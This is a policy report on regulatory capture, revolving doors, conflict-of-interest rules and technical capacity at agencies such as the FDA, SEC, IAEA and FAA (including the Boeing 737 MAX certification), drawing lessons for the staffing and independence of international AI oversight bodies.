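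Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jars up close suggested values. Some earned more when the volunteers guessed accurately, and others when they guessed high. When the volunteers knew that their adviser profited from high guesses, the adviser's suggestions were about $4 higher on average, for jars worth between $10 and $30. These volunteers discounted the advice too little and earned less than those who did not know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected volunteers to discount their advice, or because they felt that the warning made exaggeration fair.

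A medical committee differs from this experiment because its members see the evidence themselves, argue with one another and have reputations to protect. In a later experiment, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Disclosure made them more likely to turn it down so that they had nothing to declare. Disclosure therefore seems most useful when experts can still give up the interest, as the four EMA members did. When they can't or won't, disclosure is a poor substitute for recusal.

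### What strict rules cost

In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart. No cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The committee backed the drug. Within weeks, outside researchers published an analysis linking it to more heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and its makers later abandoned it. The conflict-of-interest rule had excluded the person best qualified to question the data, though a cardiologist might not have changed the vote.

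Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007, and the FDA granted fewer of them. FDA officials complained that it had become hard to fill committee seats, and Congress removed the cap in 2012. Lurie and colleagues, however, had thought that a determined agency could assemble committees largely free of conflicts, since seven of the 16 committees they studied had conflicts in no more than 20% of appearances.

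Recent figures suggest that finding experts without conflicts is harder in some specialties than others. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioid painkillers. The FDA sent 496 invitations, members stood aside 15 times, and the FDA issued one waiver, to a member with shares in two competing firms. Over roughly the same period, the cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers, while nine other drug committees received none. The figures do not include people whom the FDA never invited because it expected a conflict.

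The FDA has also made its judgements about conflicts of interest harder to check. In 2019 it withdrew its public guidance on how it decides whether a committee member has a financial conflict, and had not replaced it as of March 2026. In April 2025 it announced that it would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allows. These members openly represented industry and had no vote, so the change improved the committees' appearance more than the independence of their votes.

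The European drug companies' association, EFPIA, warned that a strict reading of the EMA's new rules could worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research becomes more specialised, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. EFPIA has an interest in looser rules, and the EMA lost none of its four affected members. But the agency has a pool of 5,276 experts, many of them from universities and hospitals. An AI body would have a much smaller pool, and the same rules would exclude a larger share of it.

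EFA (2025), a European federation of allergy and asthma patients, similarly fears that the new rules will exclude patients who have advised companies on what treatments people need. There are few patient experts, and companies seek out the same ones as regulators. In the United States, by contrast, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid too little attention to committee members from advocacy groups that take drug company money.

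## Do officials who come from or go to industry behave differently?

Outside advisers' votes are not consistently related to their company ties, and advisers take part in few of a regulator's decisions. The regulator's own examiners, inspectors and lawyers make most of the rest, and many of them move between the regulator and the industry. Researchers have studied whether these moves change how officials do their jobs at several US agencies.

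Officials who hope to leave for industry may go easy on a company so as not to annoy a future employer. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that this needs no explicit agreement of the kind a bribe requires and a whistleblower can expose, because officials can learn from past hiring what companies reward. But if companies hire former officials for their skill, ambitious officials have a reason to be strict, in order to master the rules and show that they have. Economists call this the human capital or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis. The risk in this case is that officials might favour complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

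Predictions also conflict about officials who arrive from industry. They may favour old colleagues, or they may spot problems that a career official would miss. The early evidence came from the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses US broadcasters. In 1979 William Gormley linked the arrival of commissioners from broadcasting to decisions that favoured the industry. In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen found that commissioners' industry background did little to explain their votes. But according to Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, he also found that commissioners who later took industry jobs shifted towards the industry in their last year in office.

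### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Most inventors pay a law firm to apply for a patent, and an examiner decides whether to grant it and how broad it should be. A supervisor has to approve the decision but rarely has time to review it closely. The examiner and the law firm see each other's names on every exchange, and some examiners later join one of these firms for much higher pay.

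Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office distributes applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a favourite firm. The study also accounted for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was overall. It could therefore test whether an examiner treated a future employer better than he or she treated other firms, and better than other examiners treated that firm.

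Patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to approve applications from a firm that later hired them. An examiner with the average grant rate of 63% would therefore approve about 72 to 75 of every 100 applications from a future employer.

This might be innocent if examiners simply admired the firms they later joined. Several further results make that less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, by about five percentage points in the most demanding test. Someone who wants to work in a particular city may not know which firm there will have a vacancy.
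- The favour to future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left for a law firm granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were also more likely to find a job. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.
- Patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a rough sign of lower quality.

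Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this implies explicit agreements. It may be enough that people avoid annoying someone from whom they will soon need a favour. They also found that patents granted by examiners who later left received roughly 6–9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues, which complicates the case for closing the revolving door. The revolving door may attract people who are better at the job except when they deal with a possible employer. The economist Elisabeth Kempf similarly found that analysts at private credit rating agencies rated their future employers a little too kindly but were more accurate overall.

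### Lawyers who prosecute companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces US rules on financial markets, including company accounts. Its lawyers often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. It measured the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

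Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages in cases that had any, but their other results were similar to those of lawyers who stayed or took other jobs. The clearest difference was among lawyers who joined firms with a lot of SEC defence work. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the range for such work, the cases of those who joined one at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, and were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. This fits the idea that defence firms pay for skill.

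More capable lawyers might both win bigger cases and get better job offers. The researchers controlled for education and experience, and argued that the cause matters little for policy because the SEC gets tougher enforcement either way. They also found some evidence of leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, some enforcement outcomes were weaker if the lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

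The bigger problem is that the study covers only cases the SEC has already filed. A lawyer who wants to please a future employer could drop an investigation before anyone outside the agency hears of it. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". As an indirect check, the study looked at cases with heavy media coverage, which lawyers would have found hard to drop, and found no sign of softer treatment.

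Averages can also hide favours, since a lawyer could be tough on almost everyone and easy on one firm, as the patent examiners were. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect this because they compared how the same person treated different firms, whereas the SEC study mostly compared one lawyer with another.

deHaan and colleagues also provide one of the few tests of arrivals from industry. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms got no systematically different results from the others. This gives no support to either prediction about arrivals, but it covers trial lawyers only. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on whether departing staff weakened the SEC inconclusive, and turn to its leadership instead. They worry that division heads who move through the revolving door expose the agency to cultural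 bias, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises their argument. A head of division can set priorities for hundreds of cases without deciding any of them, so a study of case outcomes would be unlikely to detect this influence.

### What banks get from former supervisors

Company hiring offers another way to test the predictions. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms that, between 2001 and 2015, appointed executives who had worked at US regulators. On the day of the announcement, the firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% more than the rest of the industry. The rise alone doesn't show which prediction is right, because investors might have expected the new executives to bring either influence or useful knowledge.

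Firms' behaviour after hiring former regulators fits the knowledge explanation better. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level, and firms also reduced their borrowing. Neither change followed when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or former officials from an agency that did not regulate them. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* also reports little evidence of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But Shive and Forster could see only public enforcement, so they conclude just that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant". A regulator may also have pressed the firm to reduce its risks, in which case the appointment would be part of the firm's response and would not have caused the reduction.

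Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online profiles of people who had worked for a US federal or state banking regulator. They found that more supervisors left for banks when enforcement was strict, and that more people also joined the regulators. If leniency earned jobs, they reasoned, fewer supervisors should have left in those periods. The schooling hypothesis predicts the pattern they found, because new rules make people who understand them more valuable. Lucca and colleagues admit that the test is "naïve to some extent". It uses totals, not individual decisions, and banks in trouble might hire any former supervisor, whether strict or lenient.

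### Two examiners for the same bank

The rotation study comes closest to an experiment. US banks with a state charter have two supervisors: the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Simply comparing supervisors would be misleading because banks can choose their charter, and a bank that planned to take risks might pick a lenient supervisor. Its later problems would then be weak evidence of the supervisor's effect.

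A 1994 law meant to cut paperwork made it possible to compare federal and state examiners at the same bank. It allowed them to take turns inspecting each bank, every 12 months or every 18 months if the bank was small. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these inspections from 1996 to 2010. Both agencies applied the same rules and rated banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Because the schedule did not depend on a bank's health, federal examiners would not consistently arrive just as a bank got worse, so each bank could serve as its own comparison.

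Federal examiners were consistently stricter than state examiners. Although the two took turns inspecting banks, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. On average, the first federal inspection in a cycle worsened a bank's rating by about 0.07 points, and the state inspection that followed improved it by about 0.05. These averages are small because ratings seldom change, but the gap between federal and state examiners was about a third of the normal variation in a bank's rating over time.

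Banks under federal supervision also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, while their lending grew at the same rate. Some began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners were due, so the true gap may be larger than the gap in ratings.

A stricter examiner isn't always a better one, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood that the bank would end up on the list of problem banks. This part of the evidence is weaker because lenient examiners weren't randomly assigned to states.

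The researchers then tried to explain why some states were more lenient:

- The local economy had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment widened the gap between federal and state ratings by around 50%.
- States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.
- State examiners were more lenient towards larger banks. State agencies live partly on fees that rise with a bank's size, while the federal agencies do not charge these banks for inspections. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand.
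- States with lenient examiners did not send more of them into finance. They sent fewer.

The last result counts against the idea that examiners were lenient in order to win jobs, but it comes from an ordinary comparison between states, based on examiners' online CVs. The rotation schedule shows that two kinds of agency apply the same rules differently, but it does not test the effect of the revolving door. Agarwal and colleagues read a high rate of moves into finance as a sign of able staff, which is plausible, but the same rate also reflects how tempted examiners are to please a future employer. The two effects could partly cancel out, and a few examiners could have favoured particular banks without changing a state's average.

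The study shows more clearly that alternating inspections weakened the stricter supervisor's influence. Before the rotation, federal and state supervisors both oversaw these banks in every period. After the change, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks under purely federal supervision, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. An international AI body that took turns with national agencies could lose influence in the same way.

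### Cooling-off laws and recruitment

US law bars senior federal officials from contacting their former agency on official matters for one year after they leave, though they may work for a company that the agency regulates. The rule applies to officials paid above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses this threshold and the pay records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 to study officials who were still in their jobs. Most earlier research could identify only those who had left.

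In about 35 agencies, unusually many people earned just under the pay threshold. The researchers estimated in July 2023 that 31% of staff there gave up about $11,000 in pay to stay below it, and in October they revised the figures to 49% and $6,400. The SEC is a good check because its staff were exempt until 2013, and their salaries began to cluster below the threshold only from 2014. Staff were evidently willing to accept lower pay to keep their job options open.

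The best evidence that a cooling-off rule can change behaviour also comes from the SEC. When the rule took effect, enforcement activity rose among SEC lawyers who earned more than its pay threshold and so lost some of their outside options. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that lawyers bound for private firms were tougher. Both results can be true if lawyers with good outside prospects fight hard in the cases they bring but bring fewer of them.

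Other results are harder to interpret. Agencies where salaries clustered below the threshold issued fewer rules and imposed less paperwork, which the researchers read as leniency. But agencies were not assigned to these groups at random, and fewer rules are not necessarily worse for the public. By contrast, a 2024 working paper by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly and oversaw more complex ones. However, agencies may give their most demanding posts to people with experience of both.

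To estimate what different policies would do, Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model of officials' choices. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, their October 2023 summary, gives these results:

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year restriction instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Lenient officials twice as likely to be caught | −50% | −4.1% |

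Longer bans achieve little in the model, partly because officials can avoid them by staying below the salary threshold. Better detection reduces recruitment more than a longer ban does, but it reduces leniency by about 12 percentage points for each point of recruitment lost, compared with about four for the longer ban. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarizes another version of the work, estimates that removing the restriction would increase leniency by almost 3%. Estimates vary between versions, but all suggest that the existing rule makes a small difference.

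The model describes the whole federal workforce, so the small recruitment effects it predicts may not apply to scarce specialists. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated bank supervisors left sooner than others. About 88% of people who joined a banking regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, but only 64% of those who joined two decades later did. A ban that makes the job less attractive would do more harm to an agency that already struggles to keep its best staff.

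Other studies of cooling-off laws, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues review, found little effect on state utility commissioners and legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff. Rules against contacting a former agency also cover only some job changes. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of over 15,000 officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, identified 692 who became registered lobbyists, about 6.5% of those who left. Most officials who leave do other work, where they can use what they know without contacting their old agency.

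### When officials were lenient and when they were strict

Leniency was clearest where one person had a lot of discretion, as with patent examiners, who decide largely alone. Banks are rated by teams, but even there Agarwal and colleagues found that federal and state examiners differed most on the score for a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

Who could see the work also mattered. An SEC lawyer's name appears on a public court file, so bringing a tough case shows defence firms the lawyer's skill. A weak patent attracts little attention, and few people outside the applicant's law firm know that the examiner was generous. Decisions to drop SEC investigations are similarly hidden, and researchers still have little direct evidence about them.

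The next employer's interests also mattered. A patent law firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its application. A defence law firm that hires an SEC lawyer usually wants someone who knows how the agency builds a case, and that lawyer's past toughness may not have hurt the firm. The staff of an AI oversight body would be closer to the patent examiners. Their most likely next employers would include the few frontier AI developers whose models they had assessed, and much of their work would be confidential. Favours would be harder to give if staff made decisions jointly and a separate team checked them later.

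These explanations rest on a handful of studies that also differ in method, and none varied one condition while holding the others constant. Almost all the evidence is about American officials, and none of the studies covered international officials, who may hope for a better post in their own government as well as a job in industry. The nearest parallel is state bank examiners, who were most lenient when local jobs were at risk. An official on secondment from a frontier AI developer's home country could feel similar pressure without ever wanting to work for the company.

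## Building technical capacity: the IAEA's inspectors and the FAA's reliance on Boeing

Even officials who are not swayed by the prospect of industry jobs need enough technical knowledge to find a company's mistakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, built its own inspectorate and laboratories, but came to depend on governments for people, money and access. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, left most of the checking of Boeing's designs to Boeing's own employees and came to depend on the company it was regulating.

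### How inspectors check a country's accounts

Under a safeguards agreement, a country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and declares them to the IAEA. Plant operators keep the records, and inspectors visit to check whether they are accurate. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure the radiation from the contents, take samples, and fit seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

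Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a storage site holds 200 containers, and a government would have to empty 10 of them to get enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors who measure 20 containers have about a 66% chance of finding an empty one, and measuring 40 raises the chance to about 90%. This works because the inspectors pick the containers, take their own measurements and look for a theft that must show up in several places. A mistake in an aircraft's design or a dangerous flaw in an AI model may show up in only one place.

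The agency analyses samples at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Particles picked up by wiping a cloth over a surface can show how far a plant has enriched uranium. The IAEA once relied on a few governments' laboratories for the most sensitive analyses, but it has had its own instrument for them since 2011. It still sends samples to a network of national laboratories under code numbers, so the analysts do not know which country each came from.

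This capacity mattered most when a powerful member disagreed with the agency. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government argued that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and tubes for enriching it. IAEA experts concluded that the Niger documents were forgeries and that the tubes were probably for rockets, and the director general reported this to the UN Security Council. His report did not prevent the war, but without its own analysts the agency would have had little basis for contradicting American intelligence. Technical skill had limits, however. Until the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the sites that Iraq declared and missed a secret weapons programme.

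### Recruiting and replacing inspectors

The IAEA employs a little under 300 inspectors. Member states fund its regular safeguards budget of roughly €160 million a year, and some governments add voluntary contributions. The inspectors establish the facts, but a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its agreement.

IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice, offered a three-year contract through open competition. Recruits can come from the kinds of organisation the agency deals with in its inspections. One class of trainees that the IAEA interviewed included a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, an engineer with 20 years at Indonesia's atomic energy agency and a former employee of British Nuclear Fuels. New inspectors take a common course in the agency's methods and train on real nuclear material at national laboratories, notably Los Alamos,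 the US weapons laboratory. Staff owe allegiance only to the agency and may not take instructions from governments, according to an IAEA recruitment brochure (2015).

Professional staff normally leave after seven years at most. IAEA's *Professional staff* explains that countries benefit when their trained nationals return, and the agency gets a steady supply of fresh knowledge. But experience is hard to replace. If each of 280 inspectors left after seven years, the agency would need 40 recruits a year, and its average inspector would have only three and a half years' experience. Inspectors who leave also need another job, often in a country where the government controls most of the nuclear work. They have the same reason to avoid annoying a future employer as the US patent examiners did.

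Governments also pay for specialists, known as "cost-free experts", to work temporarily at the agency. These experts mostly help with equipment, software and analysis. The agency gets skills that its budget would not cover, but the countries that can spare such people tend to have large nuclear industries.

### What governments can withhold

A country can refuse a particular inspector when the IAEA proposes the name or at any later time. The agency must then offer someone else, and its director general can take repeated refusals to the board. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. The director general said they made up about a third of the most experienced group working there. A frontier AI developer or its home government could have good reasons to refuse an inspector, such as a recent job with a rival, but an unlimited right of refusal would also let it remove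 the most probing inspectors.

Inspectors can lose access altogether. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had withdrawn all its inspectors from the country for safety reasons. In September its director general and Iran agreed on terms for resuming work, which the agency did not publish. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had spared, but the director general told the board that full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). The agency also depends on member states for money, and in late 2025 they owed it about €135 million in overdue contributions, enough to put its payroll at risk.

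The IAEA can at least say publicly when it does not know. Some countries with little nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that suspends most inspections, although the agency's board approved a stricter text in 2005. In a 2025 report, the agency said it could no longer draw a conclusion about these countries.

### How the FAA delegated checking to Boeing

An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets US safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate these findings to qualified people outside the agency, as it has done for more than 50 years. Most of the evidence on how this worked at Boeing comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline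 Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the House report draws heavily on Boeing's emails and on reviews by the transport department's inspector general and a panel of aviation authorities from several countries.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives. Many were company employees, and each had a contact at the agency. A 2005 rule, fully in force from 2009, let the FAA authorise a company to appoint and manage its own representatives. At Boeing, these representatives acted for the FAA while the company paid and supervised them. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer.

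By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. The FAA meant to delegate routine checks and keep anything novel or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

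### The flight-control software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

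Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. A system that looked new could bring closer FAA scrutiny and more training, and both would cost money. The table shows how MCAS moved through certification, as reconstructed by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing never reports the result |
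| June 2013 | Employees agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed-trim system, and a representative approves | Staff give MCAS little attention |
| December 2015 | A representative asks whether a single faulty sensor could affect MCAS | Nobody passes on the concern |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a version that works at lower speeds and moves the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | Test pilots learn of the change, but the offices for Boeing oversight and pilot training do not |
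| June 2016 | A representative questions repeated activations after a test pilot struggles with them | Nobody passes on the concern |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing completes its safety analyses | The FAA leaves final approval of two key analyses to Boeing |

A few hours after Boeing approved a stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

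In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS on both aircraft, and 346 people on board died. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing says in its defence that it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS had changed, and that FAA staff watched the new version in flight tests. The committee accepts that calling MCAS an extension of speed trim was technically accurate, and that some documents did describe it as new. Boeing's representatives also had no specific duty to report the slow reaction in the simulator, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Different FAA offices therefore knew different facts about MCAS, and nobody at the agency knew all of them. The international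 panel thought that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate paper on MCAS, which would probably have revealed that the system could overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers on the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. A regulator who knew the tanker's design could have asked why the airliner had less protection.

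### Was this capture?

The committee blamed regulatory capture. Its evidence of intent is stronger than Lall's for Basel II, since the 2013 emails show Boeing employees trying to avoid a "greater certification and training impact". But those emails concern one system, and the companies did not impose delegation on the FAA alone. In 2012 Congress told the agency to work with industry on its certification process. The FAA set up an advisory committee co-chaired by one of its managers, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee. This committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. Bahrami then worked for the aerospace industry's trade association and returned to the FAA in 2017 as its head of aviation safety. His career doesn't prove that he favoured anyone, but it shows how closely the FAA and the industry worked together on the rules for checking the industry's work.

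Surveys suggest that engineers at both Boeing and the FAA faced pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In an FAA survey of its safety staff, finished in early 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated inappropriately. In the aircraft certification service, 54% thought so, and 56% believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee described meetings with Boeing as "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to do so. The survey also found that 71% thought their immediate manager supported safety.

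### The case for delegation

The FAA could not have done all the certification work itself with its existing staff and budget. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider, and regulators in other countries delegate too. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded that the delegation system was effective and should continue. The best argument for delegation is the safety record. The rate of passenger deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over about 20 years, and from 2010 to 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline.

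That record is better evidence for delegation in general than for the version the FAA adopted in 2005. It also reflects better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and most of those flights used aircraft from before the change. Regulators grounded two of Boeing's main aircraft under the new system, the 737 MAX and, after battery fires in 2013, the 787. Two cases are too few to measure a risk, and delegation did not cause every fault in them. But a long run of safe flights is weak evidence about a new way of approving designs until many new designs have flown.

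### Reform, the door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each new representative whom a company selects.
- Companies may not interfere with representatives, who can speak directly to FAA staff.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
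- Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The Act also required modern cockpit alerts on aircraft certified after December 2022. Boeing's two remaining MAX models missed the deadline, and Congress waived it on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

The FAA had also delegated to Boeing the final check and certification of each finished aircraft, but it took this task back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA was therefore responsible for the MAX's final certificates when a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. Nobody died. Federal accident investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without the four bolts meant to secure it. They blamed Boeing's training and oversight of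 its factory staff, and found that weak FAA audits had contributed.

The cabin wall would have hidden the missing bolts from anyone inspecting the finished aircraft. Moving the last check from the company to the government therefore gave little protection against a mistake made earlier on the production line.

The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and had raised the cap to 47 by the summer of 2026. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks doing the final checks. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two reached similar findings. The FAA restored Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*). The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said that inspectors could now concentrate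 on finding defects earlier in production.

Having Boeing and the FAA take turns checking planes was a sensible test because it compared their judgement on the same kind of aircraft. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so good results during the trial do not show how carefully it will check once nobody is repeating the work. The FAA would learn more from unannounced rechecks.

### The minimum a regulator needs

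A regulator that can recheck only part of a company's work has to choose the right part. The FAA ended up keeping 12 of the 91 tasks on the MAX. If it had picked them at random, it would have had about a 13% chance of keeping a given flawed task. If its engineers had narrowed the dangerous tasks down to 20, including the flawed one, and picked 12 of those at random, the chance would have been 60%. But they might leave a dangerous system off that list if the company's description made it look routine. The ability to tell which systems are dangerous therefore matters more here than the number of staff.

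The two agencies' experience suggests that a regulator needs at least the following to check delegated work:

- **Its own view of what is new.** Staff must know the technology well enough to question the company's labels.
- **The means to repeat decisive tests.** The IAEA can analyse a sample itself. FAA pilots who had tried an unexpected MCAS failure in a simulator might have found the slow reactions that Boeing didn't report.
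- **Direct access.** Staff need raw results, including bad ones, and must be able to talk to the company's engineers without its managers in between.
- **Someone who follows the whole product.** That person or team must hear about every important change, so that knowledge does not stay in one office.

A regulator can't keep these skills if it delegates all the interesting work. The international panel suspected that FAA engineers lacked the insight to judge the MAX because they had been too little involved in certifying it. The inspector general had already found that the FAA's oversight often caught minor problems such as paperwork errors. Bank supervisors who only read a bank's reports on its models run a similar risk, as would an AI body whose staff never tested a model themselves.

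Skilled staff also need managers who listen to them. Before the 787's battery fires, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, according to a former colleague's testimony to Congress. Managers did not back the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided that the batteries did not need one. The FAA required a steel container only after it had grounded the aircraft.

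## The UN and EU scientific panels on AI

The scientific panels on AI that the United Nations and the European Union set up in 2026 depend much more on other people's findings than the IAEA and the FAA do, since those agencies can inspect a plant or an aircraft themselves. The UN panel reviews existing research and is not allowed to recommend policies. The EU panel can warn regulators about a particular model, and they may then investigate the company that makes it. The UN appointed several employees of technology companies to its panel, while EU law requires the EU panel's experts to be independent of every AI provider.

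### What the UN resolution requires

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Governments adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve "in their personal capacity" for three years. They produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may also write shorter briefs. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. Military AI is outside their mandate.

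The resolution has three rules on members' interests:

- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, whether financial, professional or personal, when they are nominated. Members must keep their disclosures up to date.
- No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation.
- Employees of the UN system may not be members.

The resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures, whether the public may see them, which interests disqualify a candidate or when a member must stand aside. It also does not limit the total number of members from industry. Under the affiliation rule, 20 companies could fill all 40 seats with two employees each.

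The panel's funding is similarly open to industry. The Secretary-General has to support the panel from existing resources, and the resolution invites states, foundations and the private sector to give more. Their contributions must be "made public in the interest of full transparency", but the text does not bar frontier AI developers from donating.

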